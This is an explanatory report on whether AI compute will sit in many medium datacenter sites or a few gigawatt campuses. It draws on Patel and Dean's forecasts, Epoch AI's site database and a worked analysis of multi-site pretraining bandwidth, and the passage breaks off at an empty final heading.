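# How Large AI Datacenters Will Be: Many Medium Sites or a Few Gigawatt Campuses

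## Two forecasts of how large AI datacenters will be

An AI datacenter is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The usual measure of its size is power capacity, the most electricity it can draw at once, because power limits how many chips it can hold and largely determines where a company can build it. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the city of Seattle's average power draw at about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). The largest campus in the guide, Microsoft's planned Fairwater, will need an estimated 3.3 GW. AI companies are also looking for capacity 20 or 30 MW at a time, and it is not yet clear whether the large campuses or the smaller sites will hold most of the world's AI chips.

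*Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, contains two contrasting forecasts of datacenter size. Patel is a podcaster, and Dean is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI. In one forecast, there are sites of about 100 MW nearly everywhere, and running copies of AI models work and learn inside them. In the other, companies mass-produce campuses of 1 to 10 GW that generate their own electricity, users' own devices run the models, and there is almost nothing between the devices and the campuses. Patel and Dean attach no probabilities to either forecast and say they have no "hard conclusions".

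### What each forecast assumes

The case for medium sites rests on three premises:

- The grid has spare capacity in many places in lumps of about 100 MW, but no single place has 1 or 10 GW to spare, because that much power is on the scale of a whole grid. A company that puts down modest sites here and there can soak up the excess. (Power)
- Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, calls for a large block of chips in one place. But more and more of the learning comes from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. Producing those attempts is mostly a matter of running the model. (Workload)
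- Eventually models may learn on the job. A medium site could house tens of thousands of AI instances that earn revenue and learn at the same time. (Workload)

The case for giant campuses has four:

- A company that needs 50 GW in total cannot be bothered with custom projects of 100 MW, much as a venture capitalist with billions to place will not look at small deals. (Building)
- Datacenters become a factory product. The company buys a very large plot and builds a factory on it that stamps out compute halls and blocks of power, cooling and network equipment. (Building)
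- The campus generates its own power, so the limits of the local grid stop mattering. (Power)
- Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it, moves onto users' devices. That leaves little for a medium site to do. (Workload)

The premises about building depend on the high price of chips. Patel and Dean put chips at 60 to 70% of a datacenter's cost and assume that owners write them off in three years, so every month that chips wait for a building or a power line is expensive. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost, so paying double to get it sooner could easily be worthwhile. The expense of delay is also why they expect some builders to go off the grid, since connecting a large new source of electricity to the grid takes more than five years. They doubt that spare grid capacity can support the medium-site forecast for long, because in their more bullish scenarios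 it covers growth only from 2026 to 2028.

These two arguments barely address each other. If reinforcement learning and on-the-job learning both run well at 100 MW, companies can build medium sites, but they won't necessarily do so, because the same work also runs on a gigawatt campus. The reason to build smaller sites has to come from the power premise. The campus forecast also has a weakness, because its claim that there will be little between the campus and the phone depends on inference running on devices. If inference stays in datacenters, a campus can do that work too, so the prediction of very large campuses still holds.

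The outcome could well match neither forecast. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across 23 sites, but it predicts that companies will take as much power in one place as they can get. For totals above 10 GW, it predicts linked sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

By late 2026 AI companies were seeking both small and gigawatt-scale datacenters. Santos (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*, cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had explored deals of 20 to 30 MW in Britain and the Nordic countries, that OpenAI had looked at similar ones in the Nordics, and that both had discussed such deals in the United States. OpenAI would not discuss specific talks, and Anthropic declined to comment. Over the same months OpenAI committed to another 3 GW in Georgia and 8 GW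 in Ohio. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, links the search for small deals to delays in the gigawatt projects. If that is right, the small deals are as much a stopgap as a change of plan. Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, describes the choice as one 1 GW campus or forty 25 MW sites.

An AI company that signs a deal for 25 MW may be renting part of a much larger site. Jabez Tan of the firm Structure Research told reporters that the appeal of such deals is getting a few megawatts at an existing site that already has power. News of small contracts is therefore weaker evidence for the medium-site forecast than it looks.

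### Chips, racks and sites

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers designed it for computer graphics, but it also suits AI models. Some companies, including Google and Amazon, design other AI chips that do the same job.

Datacenter builders pack GPUs into racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. The GB200 NVL72, a widely used rack from the chip company NVIDIA, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a datacenter that does no AI work commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Builders pack the GPUs this tightly because they can exchange data much faster within a rack than outside it. For the newer Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA lists 3 terabytes per second for each GPU's links to the other GPUs in the rack, and 0.45 terabytes per second for its links to everything outside. Keeping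 chips communicating at full speed gets harder as they are spread across a rack, a hall and then a whole building.

A site is a set of AI buildings close together, as a rule of thumb within 10 km, with a shared hardware owner or operator. Big sites are also called campuses. A medium site has about 20 to 300 MW of power capacity, a large site about 300 MW to 1 GW, and a gigawatt campus 1 GW or more. Patel and Dean's forecasts put nearly everything in either the gigawatt or the medium class, while Epoch AI's expectation allows for many large sites.

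### What the four workloads do with chips

How much a workload cares about the size of a site depends on how often its chips have to wait for one another.

During pretraining, chips constantly have to wait for each other. The model processes text in batches. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, used batches of up to 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words). From each batch, the chips compute a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. To process a batch quickly, developers use data parallelism, in which each group of chips gets a full copy of the model and part of the batch, and the results are then averaged. This averaging is a form of synchronization, the exchange of gradients or weights that brings all copies back into agreement. In the standard method, it happens after every batch and involves a gradient with as many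 numbers as the model has weights, so one slow link can hold up every chip in the run.

Reinforcement learning involves two jobs that run on separate sets of chips. One set generates rollouts, which are attempts at a task such as a programming problem, and a program or another model scores them. The other set, the trainer, then updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The chips that generate rollouts don't exchange gradients with each other. They send finished attempts to the trainer and occasionally receive new weights from it. The trainer's chips still have to synchronize with each other, so only rollout generation is easier to spread across distant sites. Epoch AI considers rollouts easier to parallelize than pretraining, so it tested its long-distance design on pure pretraining, the worst case.

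During inference, one running copy of the model handles each request. That copy must run on chips with fast links between them, but it does not depend on the output of other copies. In principle, a site therefore only has to be large enough to hold one copy.

In continual learning, a deployed model keeps learning from the work it does. Patel and Dean treat this as where the field is heading, not as settled practice. Their premise doesn't specify how often the copies pool what they have learned, which is the detail that matters most for site size. Merging every few seconds would create traffic like that of pretraining, but if each site learned alone all day and merged overnight, the distance between sites would matter very little.

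### From megawatts to chips

Site sizes are forecast in megawatts, but workload needs are measured in chips, so a forecaster has to convert between them. Epoch AI starts from the 132 kW that a GB200 NVL72 rack draws, adds 10% for other computing equipment, and multiplies by 1.35 for cooling and other overheads. That gives about 196 kW of site capacity per rack, or about 51,000 racks in 10 GW. The same division gives the rack counts for smaller sizes.

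The last column of the table gives computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of an NVIDIA H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That speed is about 2 petaFLOP/s (2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second). A GPU in a GB200 rack peaks at 5 petaFLOP/s, so it counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Power capacity | Size class | Racks | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
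| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 MW | Medium site | 130 | 9,000 | 23,000 |
| 100 MW | Medium site | 510 | 37,000 | 93,000 |
| 300 MW | Border of medium and large | 1,530 | 110,000 | 280,000 |
| 1 GW | Gigawatt campus | 5,100 | 370,000 | 930,000 |
| 10 GW | Gigawatt campus | 51,000 | 3.7 million | 9.3 million |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A single 100 MW site full of GB200 racks has nearly as much computing power.

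Newer chips change the ratio a lot. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, now in full production, also holds 72 GPUs but runs about 3.5 times as fast at 8-bit precision. It uses more power too. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 1,800 to 2,300 watts per Rubin GPU, depending on the setting, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for the previous generation.

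The number of Rubin GPUs that a 100 MW site can power is uncertain. NVIDIA advertises 40,000 with its MaxLPS power management, or 2,500 watts per GPU. Subtracting Epoch AI's overheads leaves about 1,700 watts, which is less than the chip alone draws at its lower setting, so NVIDIA must be assuming lower overheads or that the chips rarely all run at full power at once. A more cautious estimate is about 28,000 GPUs. It starts from the circuit board that carries two GPUs and a CPU, which draws about 4,800 watts at full power according to Chu and colleagues, then assumes 36 boards per rack and adds Epoch AI's overheads. These two estimates give a 100 MW site with Rubin chips 2.7 to 3.8 times the computing capacity in the table.

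This affects any claim that a given job needs a gigawatt. Epoch AI projected that, two years after its guide appeared, the largest training run would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That run would draw 2.7 GW at the table's ratio but between 0.7 and 1 GW with Rubin chips, which could just about fit in a large site. Counts of racks will go out of date even faster than counts of GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* describes racks of up to 600 kW, planned for the second half of 2027.

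### The forecaster's task

The first step is to measure how much AI computing sits today in medium sites, large sites and gigawatt campuses. Counting sites would mislead. If a company has ten 25 MW sites and one 1 GW campus, all using the same chips, ten of its eleven sites are medium, but 80% of its computing capacity is in the campus. A better summary is the compute-weighted median, the site size such that half of all computing capacity sits in sites at least that large, which is 1 GW for this company.

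Next the forecaster needs the smallest site that each workload can run on and the share of all chips that each workload will use. The real-estate firm JLL, whose figures Santos reports, expects inference to grow from 9% of global datacenter workloads in 2025 to 37% in 2030, and training to fall from 14% to 13%. Inference would then make up about three quarters of AI work by 2030. Reinforcement learning blurs the split because its rollouts are inference done for training.

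The next step is to consider which sizes of datacenter can be supplied, given the limits set by power, construction time, cost and neighbours' consent. A workload may run best on a 5 GW campus that no utility can connect and no builder can finish in time, or it may run well enough on 25 MW sites that cost too much to build and staff individually. The forecaster can then estimate what share of computing capacity each size class will hold at a given date, and how uncertain each estimate is.

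## Measuring the sizes of today's sites

No public register lists the world's AI datacenters, and their owners disclose little. The best public substitute is a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By late 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, the capacity that feeds the computing hardware alone, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells the data to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Any estimate of the size distribution from public data therefore has to start from Epoch AI's figures.

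### From satellite images to chip counts

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find candidate sites through company announcements, news, other organisations' databases, social media and their own earlier work, then look for them on satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI datacenter has large cooling units outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

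Nearly all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment is a good guide to how much power a site can use. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's cooling capacity from its type, number of fans and fan size. Dividing cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat gives the IT power. Multiplying that by about 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon, or 1.4 for most others, gives the total power capacity, on which the size classes are based.

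Epoch AI checks its estimates against permits and company statements. For each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that OpenAI uses, estimates of total capacity from six kinds of evidence ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The method can fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

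The next step is to convert megawatts into chips, which is easy when the owner has disclosed its chips. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) stated in a stock-market filing that the first cluster at its Colossus 2 site in Memphis had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of server power. Those processors are equivalent to 278,000 H100s, at about 2.5 each, and adding 14% for other computing equipment brings the IT power to 239 MW. Owners usually don't disclose their chips, so Epoch AI infers them from what the company was buying a quarter earlier.

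A wrong guess about a site's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than a wrong guess about its power. In June 2026 Epoch AI credited Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China with 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September the figure was 32,000, which assumes that the site runs H20s, a much slower NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market. The September figure comes from a copy of the data that the visualization group Globaia (2026) republished with Epoch AI's notes on each site. According to the notes, the researchers judge whether a finished building is running by looking for moving fans, vapour from cooling towers and cars in the car park. At Zhangbei they saw snow in the fan openings of some chillers, which suggested that those chillers were off, because warm exhaust air would have melted the snow.

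Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a gigawatt campus, but many sites near the boundary between two size classes could belong to either.

Compute and megawatts also give different rankings. In the September data, Google's Papillion site in Nebraska has 237 MW of IT power but only about 101,000 H100-equivalents, because it runs older chips. Google's Kansas City East site has 105 MW and 203,000 H100-equivalents.

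The database leaves out most small sites by design. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* sets the threshold at roughly 100 MW of IT power at full build, and lower outside the United States. With overheads, 100 MW of IT power is 120 to 140 MW of total capacity, so the 100 MW sites in Patel and Dean's first forecast fall just below the threshold. Epoch AI also mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and includes planned sites only if construction has started.

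### The record for the largest site

The table lists the successive record holders for computing capacity. The entries up to May 2026 and the projections from October 2027 on come from a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The newer Colossus 2 figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page on the site's construction, and from the late-2026 summary of the database.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Status |
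| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | Observed |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | Observed |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | Observed |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | Observed |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | Observed |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Observed |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | Observed |
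| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Observed |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Observed |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | Observed |
| Late 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | Observed |
| Early 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.8 million | Projected |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | Projected |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | Projected |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | Projected |

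A line fitted to the observations up to May 2026 rises by a factor of 3.3 a year, so the record doubles every seven months. When Epoch AI added random errors of a plausible size to the data and refitted the line a thousand times, 90% of the fits gave a yearly factor between 2.3 and 5.1. Extended beyond the fitted data to December 2026, the original line gives about 1.5 million, almost exactly what Colossus 2 now has.

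The projections deserve less trust. In June Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 1.0 million by October 2026, but the late-2026 summary still lists it at 770,000. Epoch AI also expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which the largest site would return to the trend. Extending that trend to the start of 2028 gives about 5 million, so Hyperion will be somewhat below trend even if it opens on time.

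A forecast in megawatts should use the doubling time for power, which is longer than the seven months for compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its research, lists a September 2026 finding that the record for IT power doubles every ten months. Power grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more computing per watt. Over two years, these rates multiply the largest site's power by about five and its compute by about eleven.

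The world's total AI compute is growing too, so a rising record doesn't by itself mean that compute is concentrating in the biggest sites. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of another Epoch AI estimate, estimates that the total grows 3.3 times a year, the same rate as the record, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. If both rates hold, the largest site's share will stay the same.

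The few available checks agree with this. At the end of March 2026, New Carlisle had 690,000 of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or 3.4%. In September the tracked sites had 13.9 million, which Epoch AI took to be 44% of the total. That implies a total of about 32 million. Colossus 2 then had 1.1 million of these, or 3.5%. Still, the growth rates are uncertain enough that the largest site's share could change a lot. If the record grew at its fastest plausible rate and the total at its slowest, the share would nearly double in a year. In the reverse case, it would fall by almost half.

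If every site grew at the same rate as total capacity, each site's share would stay constant even as 100 MW sites became large sites and then gigawatt campuses. A forecaster therefore needs to separate how large sites are in megawatts from how unevenly they share the total.

### The typical site and the typical chip

Epoch AI's June 2026 table gives dated figures for each site by name, so the whole distribution can be calculated from it. The right entry for each site is the latest one dated on or before 11 June, when Epoch AI published the analysis, because later entries are projections. Excluding a test row that duplicates Google's Omaha site leaves 39 operating sites with a total of 7.7 million H100-equivalents.

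The median site, Omaha, has 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts its IT power at 237 MW with the third building, or about 284 MW with overheads, which makes it only just a medium site. The compute-weighted median is twice as high, at 280,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, one of the two sites of that size, has 340 MW of IT power according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, so it is a large site.

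Most sites are medium-sized, but large sites and gigawatt campuses hold most of the compute. Thirty of the 39 sites are smaller than 280,000. The other nine hold 55% of the compute, and the five largest (Prometheus, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Wisconsin) hold 39%.

In the late-2026 summary, the five largest sites by IT power are Colossus 2 (1,246 MW), New Carlisle (1,037 MW), Abilene (824 MW), Prometheus (676 MW) and Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW). Together they have 28% of the tracked power. The earlier figure of 39% was a share of compute rather than power, and Epoch AI added dozens of sites to the database between the two figures, many of them small, so the fall to 28% is not evidence that compute is spreading out.

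Assuming Epoch AI's usual overheads, only the first three of these sites exceed 1 GW of total capacity. They account for about 20% of the tracked power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW during 2026.

### Where one site ends and the next begins

All these figures depend on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's 10 km limit is only a rule of thumb, and a site's buildings need not be on the same network. Google's sites around Omaha show how much this matters. In mid-2026 the June table had them as follows:

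| Site | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Council Bluffs (East), Iowa | 160,000 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | 140,000 |
| Lincoln, Nebraska | 130,000 |
| Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 |
| Together | 510,000 |

None of the four ranks higher than 18th on the list. Combined into one site, they would tie with Stargate Abilene for fourth place, with two thirds of the record holder's capacity.

SemiAnalysis does combine such sites. *Data Centers 2026* (2026), a comparison of the two rankings by the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that SemiAnalysis treats campuses as one "AI supercomputer" if fast networks let a training run span them. SemiAnalysis's top two entries at the start of 2026 were both Google clusters, one around Omaha and Council Bluffs and the other around Columbus, Ohio. It ranked New Carlisle fourth, although Epoch AI listed that campus as the first to reach a gigawatt.

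Combining nearby sites changes some summary statistics more than others. The next table compares the June figures as Epoch AI listed them with a version that counts the four sites around Omaha as one site and Google's Columbus and New Albany sites in Ohio as another.

| Measure | As listed | With the two Google clusters merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating sites | 39 | 35 |
| Median site | 140,000 | 150,000 |
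| Compute-weighted median | 280,000 | 430,000 |
| Share of the five largest | 39% | 39% |

Changing the definition of a site raises the compute-weighted median by half but hardly changes the other two measures of size. A forecast of the compute-weighted median therefore has to state its definition of a site, or two people could agree about every building and still disagree about whose forecast was right.

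Because Epoch AI requires a site to have a shared owner or operator, it can also count neighbouring facilities as separate sites. Google's Papillion site and Meta's Sarpy site are less than 3 km apart by the coordinates in the September data, but they are separate sites because they have different owners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a 900 MW site that Microsoft has taken on next to Stargate Abilene, and the Microsoft site also has its own entry. Neighbouring sites like these may add up to one very large load for the local utility.

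Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 separately, although both are in Memphis and belong to SpaceXAI. Together they had about 840,000 H100-equivalents in early June 2026, more than Prometheus, the largest single site at the time.

Even so, SpaceXAI has concentrated most of its compute at one site, while Google is evidently among the largest owners of AI compute without having any of the largest sites. In June Google had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at 13 operating sites, and the largest, Pryor (North) in Oklahoma, held 18% of that. SpaceXAI had half as much in total, and two thirds of it was at Colossus 2. By late 2026 Colossus 2 had grown to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 84% of what the company had in Memphis.

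Concentration of ownership is also poor evidence about site size, since a handful of companies could own thousands of medium sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That trend is compatible with either of Patel and Dean's forecasts.

Google doesn't seem to be avoiding large sites on principle. A late-2026 version of Epoch AI's summary lists Pryor (North) at 637,000 H100-equivalents, double its June figure, and Goodnight is due to reach 2.0 million in 2027. Omaha is growing within a modest power budget. Epoch AI projects that by mid-2028 it will have five buildings of 79 MW each. It estimates that the first, from 2024, has 40,000 H100-equivalents and expects the fifth to add about 400,000. The whole site would then have 904,000, more than any site in the world had in May 2026,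 on 395 MW of IT power. That would make Omaha a large site by power, but still well short of a gigawatt.

### The compute that nobody has located

Epoch AI can estimate the world's total AI compute from chip sales without knowing where the chips went. Subtracting the compute at tracked sites leaves the compute that no one has publicly located. When the database launched, its 13 sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. The tracked share rose to 26% at the end of March 2026 and 44% in September. Epoch AI puts it at 46% for 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%.

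Most of this improvement came from finding more sites and from new construction. But the unlocated amount has grown in absolute terms, from about 12.5 million at launch to 15 million in March and about 18 million in September.

The remainder almost certainly contains few record-size sites. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and a gigawatt campus is hard to hide because it has rows of chillers and its own substation. If campuses the size of Stargate Abilene made up the 18 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI would have missed about 18 of them. It does say that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States.

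Smaller sites are a more natural explanation. In the September data, the 36 sites that will be the smallest when finished averaged about 106 MW of IT power and a little over 100,000 H100-equivalents. About 170 more sites like these would account for the whole remainder, as would nearly 800 sites of 25 MW filled with GB200 racks. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount.

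The unlocated computing capacity may not all be at medium sites, though. Some of it is probably in China, since Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the September data are Chinese. Some is at older sites outside the database's scope. Amazon's standard datacenter buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside, so they may be hard to identify in satellite images. Chips also take about three months to go from sale to operation, so some are always in transit or waiting for a building. The size distribution of each of these groups is unknown.

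Rough bounds are still possible. The 36 smallest sites held 27% of tracked compute in September, or about 12% of the world's total, and nearly all of them are medium sites. If all the unlocated compute is also in medium or smaller sites, their share rises to nearly 70%. It could be slightly higher, because some sites with big plans have only a building or two running so far. The estimate for gigawatt campuses is tighter. The three known campuses have 20% of tracked power, and if they have the same share of tracked compute, they hold about 9% of the world's total. Epoch AI's uncertainty about its coverage widens that to between 6 and 16%, and any campus it has missed would raise the share.

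The compute-weighted median is harder to estimate. If the unlocated compute has the same mix of site sizes as the tracked compute, the world median is the same as the median in Epoch AI's database, which in June 2026 was a large site. But the database tracks only 46% of the total, so more than half of the world's compute could be in sites smaller than nearly all of those it lists. The median would then be a medium site of perhaps 100 MW or less.

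## Working out how much of pretraining must share a site

Pretraining is the workload most likely to need a gigawatt campus, because its chips have to synchronize weight updates after every batch. Most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips that share one copy of the model, so those chips have to be close together. But separate copies only need to exchange gradients once per batch, and a fast enough fiber link can carry that exchange over thousands of kilometres.

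### What has to stay close together

A large model is too big for one chip. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter (weight) during training. Four hold a working copy of the weight and its gradient, four hold a more precise copy of the weight, and eight hold the running averages used by the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs about 8.6 terabytes. An NVIDIA B200 GPU has about 0.2 terabytes, so the model needs at least 44 of them.

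Developers can divide the work in four main ways. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, matches each with the traffic it creates:

- Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications in each layer across chips, which have to combine their partial results inside every layer.
- Expert parallelism suits models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, of which each token uses only a few. Different chips hold different experts, so each chip sends tokens to many others and waits for the results.
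- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers, and each group passes its results on to the next.
- Data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per batch between the copies of the model.

A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fiber. Suppose a model has 100 layers and tensor parallelism needs four exchanges per layer. Splitting each layer between two sites 1,000 km apart would add 400 waits, or 2 seconds, to every pass through the model, regardless of bandwidth. Data parallelism adds one wait per batch, and a batch usually takes many passes. Developers therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism on the fastest links, within a rack or a building, and use data parallelism over longer distances. Fast links also affect which models are practical. Wojdyla reports that expert parallelism on a cluster of 72-GPU racks allowed a model about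 50% larger with roughly the same number of active parameters (those each token uses).

So each full copy of the model has to fit within one site. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, the hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as DeepSeek v3. At 16 bytes each, they would fill the memory of about 5,800 B200s, or 81 racks, which need only about 16 MW of site capacity. A real run would need more than 81 racks because it also stores intermediate results in memory, but a 100 MW site has six times that number.

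### The synchronization test

When several sites each hold a copy of the model, a simple sum determines whether they can train together:

synchronization time = distance delay + (bits sent ÷ bandwidth)

The result has to be small compared with the time the chips take to process a batch. Epoch AI sets the limit at 5% of that time, so a 100-day run takes at most five days longer. This limit is cautious because it assumes that chips sit idle during the whole exchange. In practice, they can start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for earlier layers.

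Synchronizing a frontier model after every batch takes dedicated fiber, because an ordinary business internet connection is too slow for any large model. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) and 100 milliseconds of delay, such a connection can transmit the gradients of a model with about 560 million parameters in one second.

### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI placed its 23 hypothetical sites beside gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and joined them in a ring with 4,800 km of fiber. Together, the sites would hold about 51,000 GB200 racks, which could do about 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 30% of peak speed. That is roughly 100 times as many as Grok 4's training took, and enough to train the 72-trillion-parameter model, with 4 trillion parameters active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.

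The time per batch depends on how large a batch can usefully be. A bigger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy hardly helps. In a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues, this size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated from that study and got a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs about 1.8 million batches, and finishing in 100 days allows 4.8 seconds for each.

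The exchange at the end of each batch works like this:

1. Each site divides its gradient into 23 pieces and sends them around the ring in both directions. Every site adds its own numbers to the pieces as they pass, and the totals then travel on to all the sites.
2. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). Each link carries about that much in each direction, which takes 192 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second (Pbps).
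3. The signal needs 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km. Switches add less than a millisecond.

The total is about 220 milliseconds, or roughly 4.5% of the batch time, so the design passes the test even if the chips do no other work during the exchange.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the racks' outside connections could carry it. The smallest site, at 300 MW, would have 1,530 racks with a combined 44 Pbps of outside connections, and its two links would use 12 Pbps of that.

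Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for buying and burying the fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the sites would cost $90 billion, and the racks another $150 billion. The network estimate seems to omit the optical transceivers that convert between electrical signals and light. At 800 Gbps per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels with a transceiver at both ends, so the whole ring needs 345,000 transceivers. At $5,000 to $10,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion. The network would then cost several times more than Epoch AI's estimate but still less than 5% of the cost of building the sites.

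### Where the design breaks

The weakest assumption is the batch size. No one has published a run with batches of 1.1 billion tokens, and DeepSeek v3 used at most 63 million. If the largest useful batch is smaller, the run must fit more batches into the same 100 days, with less time for each. The table shows synchronization time as a share of batch time on the same 4,800 km ring, with everything else as in Epoch AI's design.

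| Bandwidth of each link | 1.1 billion tokens (4.8 s per batch) | 250 million tokens (1.1 s) | 63 million tokens (0.27 s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 Pbps | 0.9% | 4% | 16% |
| 6 Pbps | 4.5% | 20% | 79% |
| 1 Pbps | 25% | 109% | 430% |
| 0.2 Pbps (about one MAREA cable) | 122% | 540% | 2,100% |

With batches of 250 million tokens, each link needs about 39 Pbps to meet the 5% limit, or 6.5 times the bandwidth in the design. With DeepSeek-sized batches, no amount of bandwidth would meet the limit, because the 24-millisecond delay from distance alone is 9% of the batch time. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the smallest batch that could meet the limit on this ring is about 110 million tokens.

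Distance constrains training much less when batches are large. At 6 Pbps and 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the ring could be about 9,000 km long and still meet the 5% limit.

The model's size matters less than one might expect. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so:

- time per batch = 6 × active parameters × tokens per batch ÷ cluster speed
- time to send the gradient = 16 × total parameters ÷ bandwidth

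Dividing the second by the first gives the share of time spent sending:

(16 ÷ 6) × (total ÷ active parameters) × cluster speed ÷ (tokens per batch × bandwidth)

Doubling a model's size doubles both the time to send it and the time to train it on each batch, so size alone doesn't change the bandwidth needed. The ratio of total to active parameters does, and it is 18 in Epoch AI's example. Long-distance training gets harder when developers use more experts per active parameter or faster chips. With Rubin chips, the same 10 GW would train about three times as fast, so the links would need up to three times the bandwidth unless the batches also grew.

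The same arithmetic applies to ten medium sites of 100 MW each, or 1 GW in total, again training for 100 days with Epoch AI's ratio of tokens to parameters. The model shrinks to about 23 trillion parameters and the critical batch to about 620 million tokens, which leaves 8.4 seconds per batch. On the same ring, links of 0.9 Pbps would be enough. Burying the fiber would still cost about $256 million, because a trench costs the same however little fiber it holds. That is close to 3% of the construction cost of 1 GW, compared with 0.3% for 10 GW. Dedicated networks are therefore relatively more expensive for small clusters, unless the sites are close together or can rent existing fiber.

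### Why companies would still prefer one campus

Epoch AI thinks a company with the choice would put everything in one place. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and save checkpoints, the copies of a run's state from which it can restart. A company with twenty-three sites would also have to deal with many permitting authorities and find skilled workers and materials in many places. The fiber is cheap, but getting permission to lay it across state lines could be complicated.

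A campus is also more flexible, because any method that works across distant sites also works on a campus, but not the other way round. A company that commits to scattered sites is betting that no better training method will need faster links. The current shift towards synthetic data and reinforcement learning favours scattered sites, but Epoch AI warns that a new advance could reverse this.

These are reasons to pay extra for a campus, but pretraining is possible without one. If a company can get 2 GW at one site this year, it will probably take it. If it must choose between 300 MW at each of several sites now and 2 GW at one site in three years, the slowdown of about 5% from using several sites looks small compared with the wait.

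### What companies run today

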